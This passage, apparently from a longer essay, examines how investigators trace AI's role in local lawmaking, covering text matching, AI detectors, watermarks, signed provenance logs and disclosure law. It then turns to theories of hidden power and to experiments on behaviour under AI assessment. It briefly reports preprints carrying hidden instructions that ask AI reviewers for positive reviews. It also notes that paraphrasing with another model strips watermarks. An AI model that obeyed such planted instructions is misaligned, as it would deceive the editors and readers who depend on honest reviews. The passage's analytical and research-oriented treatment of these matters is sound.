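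The simplest version of the method cuts each text into overlapping runs of words and counts how many the texts share. For example, the rule "data centers shall use closed-loop cooling systems that recirculate water" contains eight runs of three words. If a second city changes "shall" to "must", five of the eight remain, and software that tolerates small differences will report a match. If a chatbot rewrites the rule as "each facility must cool its equipment with water that it keeps reusing", the policy is the same but none of the runs remain, so the software finds no match.

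The best-known use of text matching is *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), an investigation by USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity. Their software compared nearly a million bills with model legislation, the ready-made bills that companies and advocacy groups give to legislators. Over eight years, legislators introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from these models, and more than 2,100 became law. The search could only find copies of models that the reporters had collected, so the true number was probably higher.

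The error rate of text matching depends on the collection of sources and on how much similarity counts as a match. Investigators can measure it for their own search. If people read 200 reported matches and find that 30 are only standard legal phrases, 170 are real. If the software also finds 60 of 100 copies that the investigators planted, it catches about 60% of copies, and the true total is nearer 283 (170 ÷ 0.6) than 170. The planted copies have to resemble real ones, because a chatbot's paraphrases are much harder to catch than a lobbyist's template.

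A match also doesn't show who copied whom, since both texts may derive from a third. Like Kingsland, the Georgia city of Statesboro required closed-loop cooling and limited noise, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Statesboro council approves data centers ordinance after hearing opposed citizens*. Late changes to the ordinance included a ban on the largest "hyperscale" data centers and stronger requirements for sound studies. The city's Greener Boro Commission suggested some of the late changes and council members suggested others. Ordinary meeting records were more useful there than software would have been, because people argued for their ideas in public and a newspaper could report where they came from.

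### Detectors and the Fulton County dispute

AI-text detectors work without a source text for comparison. Some measure how predictable each word is, given the words before it, and others learn the differences from many examples of human and AI writing. Their error rates vary widely. When OpenAI released a detector in January 2023, it reported that the tool caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. It withdrew the tool six months later because of low accuracy.

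Those rates would make a poor basis for accusing anyone. If AI wrote 300 of 1,000 ordinances, the detector would flag 78 of those 300 and 63 of the others. Only 55% of the flags would be correct, and the detector would miss 222 that AI wrote.

Detectors have since improved a great deal. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), found that the best commercial tool they tested almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse. But they tested it on texts such as product reviews, news articles and résumés, and it may do worse on legal drafting, which is unusually predictable even when people write it. In 2023, several detectors labeled the US Constitution as AI-written. Accuracy can also depend on who the writer is. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023) found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, about 61% of English essays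 by non-native speakers.

A dispute in Fulton County, Georgia, shows the limits of using AI detectors to trace where a proposal came from. Commissioner Dana Barrett ran four resolutions on the county commission's agenda through a detection tool and said AI had written them. The resolutions would have changed the ethics rules and the policy on public comment. Marvin Arrington Jr., who introduced three of them, neither confirmed nor denied using AI, but objected that Barrett had declared his work "100% AI" without calling him first. The commission tabled the resolutions or left them without a vote, as FOX 5 Atlanta's *Should officials use AI to write laws?* reported.

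FOX 5 Atlanta gives neither the tool's name nor its error rate. Four flags may be little stronger evidence than one, because all four texts were in the style of county resolutions and one commissioner introduced three of them. If that style misled the tool once, it would probably do so every time. For four unrelated human texts, the chance of wrongly flagging them all would be about one in 15,000 at OpenAI's old error rate of 9%.

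The commissioners were also arguing about the origins of different things. Barrett tested the wording, but she was worried about ideas that might "slip into our legislation". Arrington replied that technology doesn't establish policy priorities, which is a claim about issues and could be true even if the detector was right. Commissioner Ellis, who introduced the fourth resolution, said that he uses such tools to refine his thoughts, but no detector can show how much a thought changed in the process. Public comment rules affect who can bring an issue to the commission, so it matters who wanted the change, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

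Detectors are more useful for groups of documents than for single ones, because an auditor can correct for known errors. If a detector flags 25% of a state's new ordinances, catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 5% of human text, the estimated share with AI wording is

(0.25 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.24

This approach avoids accusing any individual, but the correction requires error rates measured on ordinances. If the tool wrongly flags 15% of human-written ordinances instead of 5%, the estimate falls to 13%.

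### Watermarks

A company can make its model's text easier to identify by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, describes software that uses the previous word to sort the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, then nudges the model toward green words. (Models work with word fragments, but the principle is the same.) People who don't know the lists choose green words about half the time.

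To check a text of T words, g of them green, an investigator calculates

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

A 200-word passage written by a person should contain about 100 green words. If it contains 140, z is 5.7, a score that fewer than one in 100 million human-written texts would reach by chance. Suppose a city attorney then rewrites half the passage, leaving about 120 green words. z falls to 2.8, which about 0.3% of human-written texts would reach. That is still suggestive for one document, but a search of 10,000 human-written ordinances would produce about 30 false alarms.

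Watermarks work only if the company that runs the model adds them and someone with access to the word lists behind them checks for them. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot, but an official can remove much of the watermark by asking another company's model to paraphrase the draft. Legal text also gives a model fewer words to choose between, which weakens the watermark. A watermark in Kingsland's noise limits would have traced them to ChatGPT but not to DeKalb.

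### Signed logs

Cities could keep a record while they draft, which would spare investigators most of this reconstruction. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, published one for provenance records in 2013, called PROV. It describes the history of a document with entities (things such as files), activities that use or produce them, and agents who bear some responsibility. A PROV record of Kingsland's backflow fees could contain these statements:

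- The October 2025 chat session generated the draft fee resolution.
- Spell and ChatGPT took part in the session.
- The adopted resolution derives from the draft.

For the data center ordinance, the record would also show that the chat session used the DeKalb draft. Anyone could then trace the adopted text back through each step.

PROV doesn't protect a record against later changes, but a digital signature can reveal them. The software calculates a short fingerprint of each entry combined with the previous entry's fingerprint, then signs the result with a secret key. If someone later alters or removes an entry from the middle, the fingerprints no longer match. False alarms are practically impossible, so the main weakness of a signed log is that it can't show what was never recorded. Mayor Lund's unsaved chats and a lobbyist's phone call would be missing. PROV also has no standard field for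 who raised an issue or supplied an idea. A city could add one, but someone would have to fill it in honestly.

Simpler records exist. The City of San Jose's *San Jose Generative AI Guidelines* tell staff to cite generative AI, record each use on a form, and keep a separate account for city work. Forms depend on staff remembering to fill them out. In July 2024, Everett told its employees to label AI material they release to the public for policy decisions, but Sanford found several later examples without labels. In one, ChatGPT wrote the mayor's entire letter to a member of Congress about police drones from a three-sentence prompt.

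### What disclosure law requires

The most relevant rule is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires those who use AI to generate text, and publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, to disclose that AI generated it. This requirement doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The article doesn't specify how careful the review must be.

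Kingsland is outside the EU, but its ordinances would fit the exemption well, because the city takes responsibility for them and Spell says that a person reviews each one. The duty might not apply to ordinances anyway, since their main purpose is to bind people rather than inform them. It would more plausibly cover the city's public apology. If someone had reviewed the text, nobody would have had to tell the council or residents about ChatGPT.

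Article 50 also requires companies that supply AI systems to mark their output in a form that machines can detect. The duty doesn't apply if the system only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user gave it. This exemption roughly separates supplying words from supplying ideas. A faithful rewrite of DeKalb's rules might therefore be exempt, while the backflow package, which grew from one sentence, should need marking.

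In the United States, no single federal statute covers how public bodies use AI, according to Jones Walker's *AI In City Hall* (2026). Texas requires government bodies to disclose certain AI interactions, which is different from disclosing who drafted a law. Several other states have rules that mainly bind state agencies rather than cities. Local rules often concern accuracy. Centralia, Missouri, now requires its staff to verify AI-generated content and can discipline or fire those who go beyond the uses their supervisors authorize, according to KBIA's *'An extra layer of protection'* (2026). An accuracy check can miss a policy choice that came from AI, such as setting a fee at $50, because the amount is not a factual claim.

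Some officials disclose more than they have to. The Florida League of Cities' *city spotlights meetings and minutes* (2025) reports that Clearfield, Utah, published minutes stating that staff had made them with the transcription service Otter.ai and ChatGPT, and that the city recorder gives final approval. Public records law may reveal more than any disclosure rule, since Hsieh used it to get Spell's sessions. According to Jones Walker, prompts and chat histories may qualify as public records in Florida, depending on their content and use.

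Disclosure can also affect which proposals get a hearing. In 2023, Porto Alegre, Brazil, enacted one of the first known AI-generated ordinances. Ramiro Rosário, a city councilman, had asked ChatGPT for a proposal to stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. His colleagues passed it unanimously before he revealed that ChatGPT had written it. He told the Associated Press that the proposal wouldn't even have come to a vote if he had said so earlier. Rosário had raised the issue and supplied the main idea himself. If he was right about his colleagues, a disclosure rule would have kept a human idea off the agenda because ChatGPT wrote the text.

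### Why origin is not influence

Tracing an idea to its source doesn't show what difference the source made. The political scientist John Kingdon made a similar objection in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He argued that ideas can come from anywhere and that tracing them back never ends, because every source has a source of its own. Kingsland's cooling rule, for example, came from DeKalb, whose officials presumably got it from somewhere else. Kingdon thought it more important to ask why an idea takes hold.

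An AI system can be the source of a provision and have almost no influence on it. If Kingsland's water department would have charged $45 for an inspection without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT raised the fee by only $5, even though it was the sole source of the $50 figure. The Title VI policy might have been very similar whoever wrote it, because federal law determines much of its content.

An AI's influence is harder to detect when the ideas came from elsewhere. ChatGPT may have dropped some of DeKalb's rules when it rewrote them. Every remaining idea would still have come from DeKalb, so the AI's share of the ideas would be zero, even though its rewrite would have determined which rules the council saw. Comparing the two texts clause by clause would reveal any omissions. ChatGPT may also have affected how many issues reached the council. Spell said that it let him hand off grunt work and get out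 into the field. If he would otherwise have had no time to write a data center ordinance, the tool helped put the subject on the agenda even though it didn't suggest it.

Provenance still helps in studying influence because it shows where to look. For the inspection fee, an investigator could ask the water department what it would have charged and send Spell's one-sentence request to the same model again, if it is still available. If 20 runs produced fees from $25 to $150, the $50 fee would look like an accident. If nearly all produced $50, other cities that accepted the same offer may now charge it too.

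Provenance starts from what a council adopted, so an investigator needs the earlier methods to identify omissions. The failure to hold a hearing undid Kingsland's data center ordinance, and a record of where each provision came from would not have shown this.

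## Anticipated reactions: proposals that people never make

When nobody makes a proposal, researchers have no wording to match and no chat to export. The shopkeepers on the council kept the road charge out of the planning officer's report without writing a letter or casting a vote. Carl Friedrich, a political scientist at Harvard, described this pattern in 1937 and returned to it in a chapter of *Man and His Government* (1963). His rule of anticipated reactions holds that people adjust their behavior to the response they expect from someone who can help or harm them.

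### Why a record of events misses it

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl measured A's power over B as the probability that B does something if A acts, minus the probability that B does it if A doesn't. He also required A's act to come before B's response.

Suppose a shopkeepers' association sometimes writes to the planning officer to oppose road charges. If the officer fears the association enough to be certain to leave the charge out whether or not a letter arrives, Dahl's measure of its power over the officer is 1 − 1 = 0. The association would get the same score if the officer had never heard of road charges. It would score higher if the officer were less afraid and gave way only after receiving a letter. Among people who would all eventually give way, Dahl's measure therefore gives the association the lowest score for power over those who give way before it acts.

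### Preferences as causes

In 1953 the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon proposed treating power as a causal relation that runs one way, from A's behavior to B's. Anticipation makes this hard to apply, because the officer's omission comes before any vote by the shopkeepers and prevents it. The immediate cause of the omission is the officer's expectation, so a researcher has to find out what the officer expected.

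In *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975), Jack Nagel looked for the cause in A's preferences instead. He defined power as an actual or potential causal relation between someone's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. Letters, threats and votes are only some of the ways a preference can affect an outcome.

According to *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power* (Samuel and Zelditch, 1986), Nagel used expected utility to explain Friedrich's rule. In that theory, a person multiplies the value of each possible result by its perceived probability, adds up the products, and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose the officer values an adopted road charge at 10 and a public row with the shopkeepers at −4. If the officer thinks the charge has a 10% chance of passing and an 80% chance of causing a row, proposing it is worth 1 − 3.2 = −2.2, so the officer leaves it out.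 If the shopkeepers were known to be indifferent, those chances might be 50% and 20%, and proposing it would be worth 5 − 0.8 = 4.2.

Samuel and Zelditch think such theories still overstate how visible power is. They argue that open threats and penalties become rarer as a power relation settles. Expectations about how others will react can come from a person's own experience, someone else's report, dealings with similar people, or tradition. A new planning officer may avoid proposing road charges because a predecessor advised against it, even though the shopkeeper who caused the original row has retired. An investigator who searches only the current officer's files will miss the cause.

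To estimate a causal effect in Nagel's sense, a researcher needs three things:

1. a measure of A's preferences that doesn't rely on the outcome;
2. differences in those preferences between places or over time, for reasons unrelated to whatever else affects the outcome;
3. a record of what was proposed in every case, including the cases in which nothing happened.

Suppose a confidential survey finds that shopkeepers oppose road charges in 20 towns and don't mind them in another 20. Officers propose a charge in 1 of the towns where shopkeepers are opposed and in 9 of the others. The proposal rates differ by 40 percentage points, even if no shopkeeper ever complained. But shopkeepers may oppose the charge most in towns where nearly everybody drives, and officers there may be responding to residents. The matched comparison over time that suits Crenson's question would help here too.

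Someone can also get an outcome by luck. *Power and Luck* discusses the philosopher Brian Barry's definition of luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying. For Barry, a person's power increases with the opposition they could overcome. If nobody in a town wants a road charge, its shopkeepers are lucky. Whether they also have power depends on what would happen if most residents came to want one. Nagel's definition instead requires asking what would happen if the shopkeepers' preferences changed. A researcher can't answer either question by surveying one town at one time.

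### What vetoes do and don't reveal

Political scientists have studied this problem in most detail for the US president's veto. Cameron and McCarty's *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (2004) starts from the setter model, with Congress as the drafter and the president as the ratifier. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds majority, so the override pivot, the member whose vote completes that majority, also matters.

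Suppose current policy is at 30 and Congress most prefers 80. Everyone knows everyone else's preferences, and each player prefers whichever policy is closer to their own ideal.

| President's ideal | Override pivot's ideal | Law that Congress passes | Vetoes | Effect of the veto power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 70 | 0 | 10 |
| 50 | 60 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 45 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the president will accept anything up to 70, so Congress asks for 70. In the middle row, the pivot would accept anything up to 90, so Congress can ignore the president. In the bottom row, the president is happy to sign. The president never vetoes anything, but the veto power moves the law by 10 points in the top row and not at all in the others. Cameron and McCarty conclude that we can't learn anything about how much power the veto confers from how often presidents use it.

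In this model, vetoes occur only when Congress is unsure what the president will accept. Suppose there are no overrides, and Congress thinks there is a 70% chance that the president's ideal is 50 and a 30% chance that it is 40. A president at 40 would refuse anything above 50. If Congress asks for 70, it gets 70 with probability 0.7 and stays at 30 otherwise, an average of 58. That is better than a certain 50, so Congress asks for 70, and the president vetoes 30% of such bills. If the chance of the tougher president rises to 60%, the average from asking for 70 falls to 46, so Congress asks for 50 instead. The tougher reputation triples the president's effect on the law, from 10 points to 30, while vetoes fall to zero. Similarly, an office that rejects few AI drafts may still have a large effect on what the AI proposes.

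Cameron, in *The Presidential Veto*, counts 434 vetoes between 1945 and 1992, about 2% of enactments. The rate reached 20% for very important enactments when different parties held the presidency and Congress. Many of the other vetoes were of trivial bills, such as the 1947 bill for the relief of one child's legal guardian that President Truman vetoed. He signed or vetoed hundreds of such private bills, so a raw count of vetoes mostly reflects the number of private bills.

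Cameron's book *Veto Bargaining* measures vetoes and the concessions Congress makes when it passes a new version of a vetoed bill. The book estimates legislators' positions from all their recorded votes, then uses the votes on both versions to estimate how far the bill moved and in which direction. The estimates confirm that concessions matter, but they cover only vetoed bills. Cameron thinks the "silent tempering" of bills that were never vetoed may be even more significant. Nobody has measured its overall effect, because every US president has had the veto and there is no president without it to compare.

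History may offer a partial substitute. Some scholars argue that early presidents used the veto only to protect the Constitution, until Andrew Jackson vetoed the Maysville Road bill in 1830 and the recharter of the national bank in 1832 partly on policy grounds. Cameron and McCarty point out that if so, bills the president opposed should have become law more often before the change than after it. The test works only if existing policies were about as far from the president's wishes in both periods, which may not be true.

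Presidents also announce what they will refuse. *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* reports that vetoes fell sharply over three decades in which presidents routinely threatened them. A threat leaves a record, but it may be a bluff. Rejections can also mislead. The political scientist Gilmour finds that Congress often passes bills it knows the president will veto, to show voters where each side stands. A rejected option in an AI draft may mislead in a similar way if someone added it as a decoy.

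### Recovering the missing proposals

A researcher can look for missing proposals when what a gatekeeper is known to accept suddenly changes. An article from the Cato Institute suggests that Congress may have had substantial and regular influence over the US Federal Trade Commission, contrary to the idea that the agency was free of congressional control. An agency that Congress seldom corrects could be out of control or perfectly obedient. To tell the two apart, Barry Weingast and Mark Moran studied changes in the oversight committees' membership, and found in 1983 that the commission's choice of cases followed the committee members' preferences.

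The same design works for a council. Suppose a regional legal office is known for blocking road charges, and officers in its 50 towns together propose two a quarter. A new head announces that the office will consider them. Officers make 14, 7, 6 and 6 proposals in the next four quarters, while proposals in a neighboring region rise from 2 to 3 a quarter. The lasting rise is about 4 a quarter, or 3 after subtracting the neighbors' increase. The first quarter's 14 probably include a backlog, so a study that stopped there would exaggerate how much the old policy suppressed. If proposals rise after the announcement but not when the office quietly changes its policy, that is good evidence that officers' expectations were responsible.

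Random assignment gives a cleaner comparison. A researcher could ask 450 officials to propose one measure for the jammed main street, and tell them at random that nobody will screen it, that a colleague will, or that an AI system will:

| Who the officials expect to screen the proposal | Officials | Propose a road charge |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 150 | 30 (20%) |
| A colleague | 150 | 18 (12%) |
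| An AI system | 150 | 9 (6%) |

The researcher has to count proposals before any screening, or the results will mix what people withheld with what the screener rejected. In this invented example, expecting an AI screener reduces proposals for road charges by 14 points compared with expecting no screener, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 21. The 6-point gap between the AI system and the colleague could be due to chance. Without the group that expects no screener, the researcher would miss that expecting the colleague to screen proposals also discourages some people.

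A researcher can also compare what people submit privately with what they submit visibly. Half the officials list measures they think are worth considering on a form their managers will never see, and the other half write lists for their managers. If 34% of the private lists include the road charge but only 12% of the visible ones do, about 22% of officials would withhold it. Officials have to believe that the form is private, which is difficult in an office of six. The comparison also reveals only withheld options, because an official who has avoided road charges for so long that the idea no longer comes to mind will leave them off even a private list.

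### Searches after the 2013 disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The public learned about the agency's practices that month while the practices themselves stayed the same, so researchers used the date to look for a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful acts because they fear how someone may react.

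Jonathon Penney (2016) studied monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects over 32 months. He chose the subjects from keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. After June 2013, views dropped by between a fifth and a third, depending on the calculation, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker examined 282 search terms in 11 countries on Google Trends, which scores a search's popularity from 0 to 100. Raters had judged how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government. Searches for the riskier terms fell by about two points.

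The two estimates differ greatly in size, though they measure different things. Penney's is more likely to reflect other events, since the Boston Marathon bombing took place in April 2013 and interest in terrorism may have been falling in June anyway. He compared the articles with others on less sensitive subjects to reduce this problem, but no comparison group reacts to the news in exactly the same way. Marthews and Tucker's comparison is stronger because it covers many terms that differ in sensitivity. However, Google Trends gives relative popularity, so it can't show how many searches people decided not to make. Sören Preibusch (2015) found that the disclosures caused only a brief rise in interest in privacy, which makes a lasting change in reading habits less plausible. Still, people may avoid a page without looking up how to protect their privacy.

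Friedrich's rule doesn't fit these studies well. People may have avoided reading about car bombs because they feared an official's reaction, but the agency presumably had no wish to stop them reading an encyclopedia. The chilling effect would then result from the agency's power but wouldn't be an outcome it wanted, so by Nagel's definition it wouldn't be an exercise of power over reading.

### Behavior under AI assessment

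The best experiments on how people adjust to an AI gatekeeper concern job and college applications. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. People who expected an AI system to assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human assessor.

One study asked people to rate how they approach tasks, on a scale where 7 is the most analytical. Among the 1,138 people who completed both rounds, the group that nobody was going to assess averaged 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. Expecting either assessor therefore raised people's ratings, but expecting an AI raised them more than twice as much.

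In another study, 1,789 people ranked eight attributes by how well each described them. Those who expected an algorithm to judge them ranked the analytical attributes higher. This is better evidence than the self-ratings, because participants knew their rankings would decide whether they joined a paid research pool.

Adding a person to the process reduced the effect but did not remove it. In the last experiment, some people learned that an AI would handle the early stages of assessment and a human would make the final decision. They presented themselves as more analytical than people who expected only a human, but less so than people who expected only an AI. A council that keeps the final vote may therefore still receive proposals that officials have adjusted to suit an AI screener.

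Goergen and colleagues also calculated that if a job required an average score above 6, 27% of participants would qualify only under AI assessment. That figure probably overstates the effect, because someone who scores 5.8 one week and 6.2 the next would cross the threshold even with the same assessor. The main results don't include the natural comparison, which is the proportion who would qualify only under human assessment.

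The effect was weaker in the field. In a pilot on the freelancing site Upwork, 278 applicants rated themselves 4.41 when they expected an AI and 4.02 when they expected a recruiter, but the researchers could not guarantee random assignment. Among 1,421 applicants to other jobs, those who suspected an algorithm more strongly also reported adjusting their behavior more, but the correlation was 0.12, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation.

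People acted on a belief about AI that may have been wrong. When Goergen and colleagues asked participants to write down why an algorithm might value emotion and intuition, the effect disappeared and slightly reversed. Oddly, Nagel's definition implies that if applicants present themselves as more analytical to satisfy a preference the employer doesn't have, the change isn't a result of the employer's power, because its preferences didn't cause it. Publishing a screener's real criteria would correct a mistaken belief, but it would also tell people exactly what to write.

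These participants described themselves and did not propose policies, but one exploratory result comes closer to agenda control. People who expected an AI also played down their creativity, willingness to take risks, and attention to ethical and social matters. If officials did the same in their reports, options that rest on fairness would be among those most likely to disappear. An experiment would be needed to show whether officials do this.

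In July 2025, Nikkei found 17 research preprints from 14 institutions containing hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as a request for positive reviews only. This shows that some authors tailor their papers to the AI reviewers they expect. An investigator can find hidden instructions because they are in the text, but an author who drops an argument because a model might mark it down leaves no trace in the submission.

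Evidence on users who stop asking for what a model refuses is scarce, partly because refusal logs record only the requests people still make. Suppose a drafting tool refuses 100 of its 1,000 requests in January. Users learn what it won't do, and in June it refuses 18 of 918. The refusal rate has fallen from 10% to 2%, which a supplier might present as an improvement even though the tool's rules haven't changed. If the supplier relaxes the rules and tells its users, the number of such requests may rise back toward 100, and the increase would measure how many requests people had stopped making.

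### When the tool handles an option badly

Suppose the drafting tool writes a sound one-way order in minutes but gets the exemptions and penalties wrong in a road charging scheme. The planning officer drops the road charge because fixing the draft would take too long. Nobody has threatened the officer, who faces no punishment from the tool.

Before the tool arrived, every measure took about 20 hours to draft. Now most take 2, but the road charge still takes 20. With 40 hours, the officer could once write two measures, so choosing the road charge meant giving up one other. Now it means giving up ten, more than for any other item on the list. Dropping it saves the town money and also narrows the options the council sees.

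So the omission is a cost saving, and whether it is also a nondecision depends on who wanted the charge. If residents had petitioned for it, the officer's decision fits the narrow definition, provided it thwarted a challenge to the interests of decision-makers. The cost motive doesn't rule that out, because the 1970 definition refers to a decision's results. The bypass was different because the road itself was unaffordable, whereas here only the paperwork is expensive. If nobody had asked for the charge, the omission is at most a nondecision in the broad sense, because the tool's uneven skill favors some policies over others.

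Nagel's definition helps identify whose power is involved. If the supplier neglected road charges because its biggest customers dislike them, those customers' preferences shaped the agenda of a town they may never have heard of. If the tool handles road charges poorly only because few towns have them and it had few examples to learn from, no one's preference caused the weakness. The weakness may then last, since officers who avoid the subject give the supplier no reason to improve the tool.

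The officer's explanation could also be an excuse. An investigator could test this by giving a random half of 200 officers a finished, correct road charge clause. Suppose 8% of officers without the clause include the charge in their reports. If 30% of those with it do so, the work of drafting was keeping the charge out. If only 9% do, the officers were probably worried about the shopkeepers and used the tool as an excuse.

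### Is prediction a fourth face of power?

Tumin and Edelmann (2025), in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, argue that AI creates a fourth face of power, after decisions, agendas and the shaping of preferences. Pre-emptive power means forecasting what is likely to happen and acting before it does. They distinguish it from "anticipatory influence", which only shapes the information and options that others see. Such influence becomes pre-emptive power when a system can act on its forecasts, either alone or closely with people. By the time anyone makes a visible decision, the system has filtered out many possible futures.

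In Friedrich's usual case, the weaker party predicts how the stronger one will react and holds back, whereas in Tumin and Edelmann's, whoever runs the system predicts what everyone else will do and acts first. For example, a city's software might forecast a campaign for rent control in one district, and officials might offer its likely leaders a grant before anyone has called a meeting. Friedrich's rule, read narrowly, doesn't cover this case because the tenants never anticipated a reaction.

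But powerful people anticipated others long before AI. Springdale's village board did, and Congress does when it writes bills with the veto in mind. Bachrach and Baratz's nondecisions already cover stopping a challenge early, so prediction is better understood as a way the second face of power operates than as another face. Some of Tumin and Edelmann's examples, such as hospitals that use forecasts to prioritize patients, need not involve any conflict of wishes. Their paper is a conceptual discussion piece and doesn't test whether AI forecasts shift outcomes in a way that older forecasts did not.

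Tumin and Edelmann identify a change in speed and scale, and they ask good practical questions about who set the objectives a system pursues, who chose its data, and who fixed the thresholds at which it acts. Nagel would examine the preferences of those people.

Automated anticipation can also be easier to study than the human kind, because software can store its forecasts. Suppose a drafting tool drops 200 options in a year because it predicts that councils would reject them. Councils never vote on those options, so no one finds out which forecasts were wrong. An auditor could have the tool send a random 20 of them to councils anyway. If 5 passed, the auditor could estimate that about 50 of the 200 would have passed, with a 95% range of roughly 17 to 98. The planning officer who feared the shopkeepers could have made the same check by occasionally proposing a road charge, at the risk of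 a public row.
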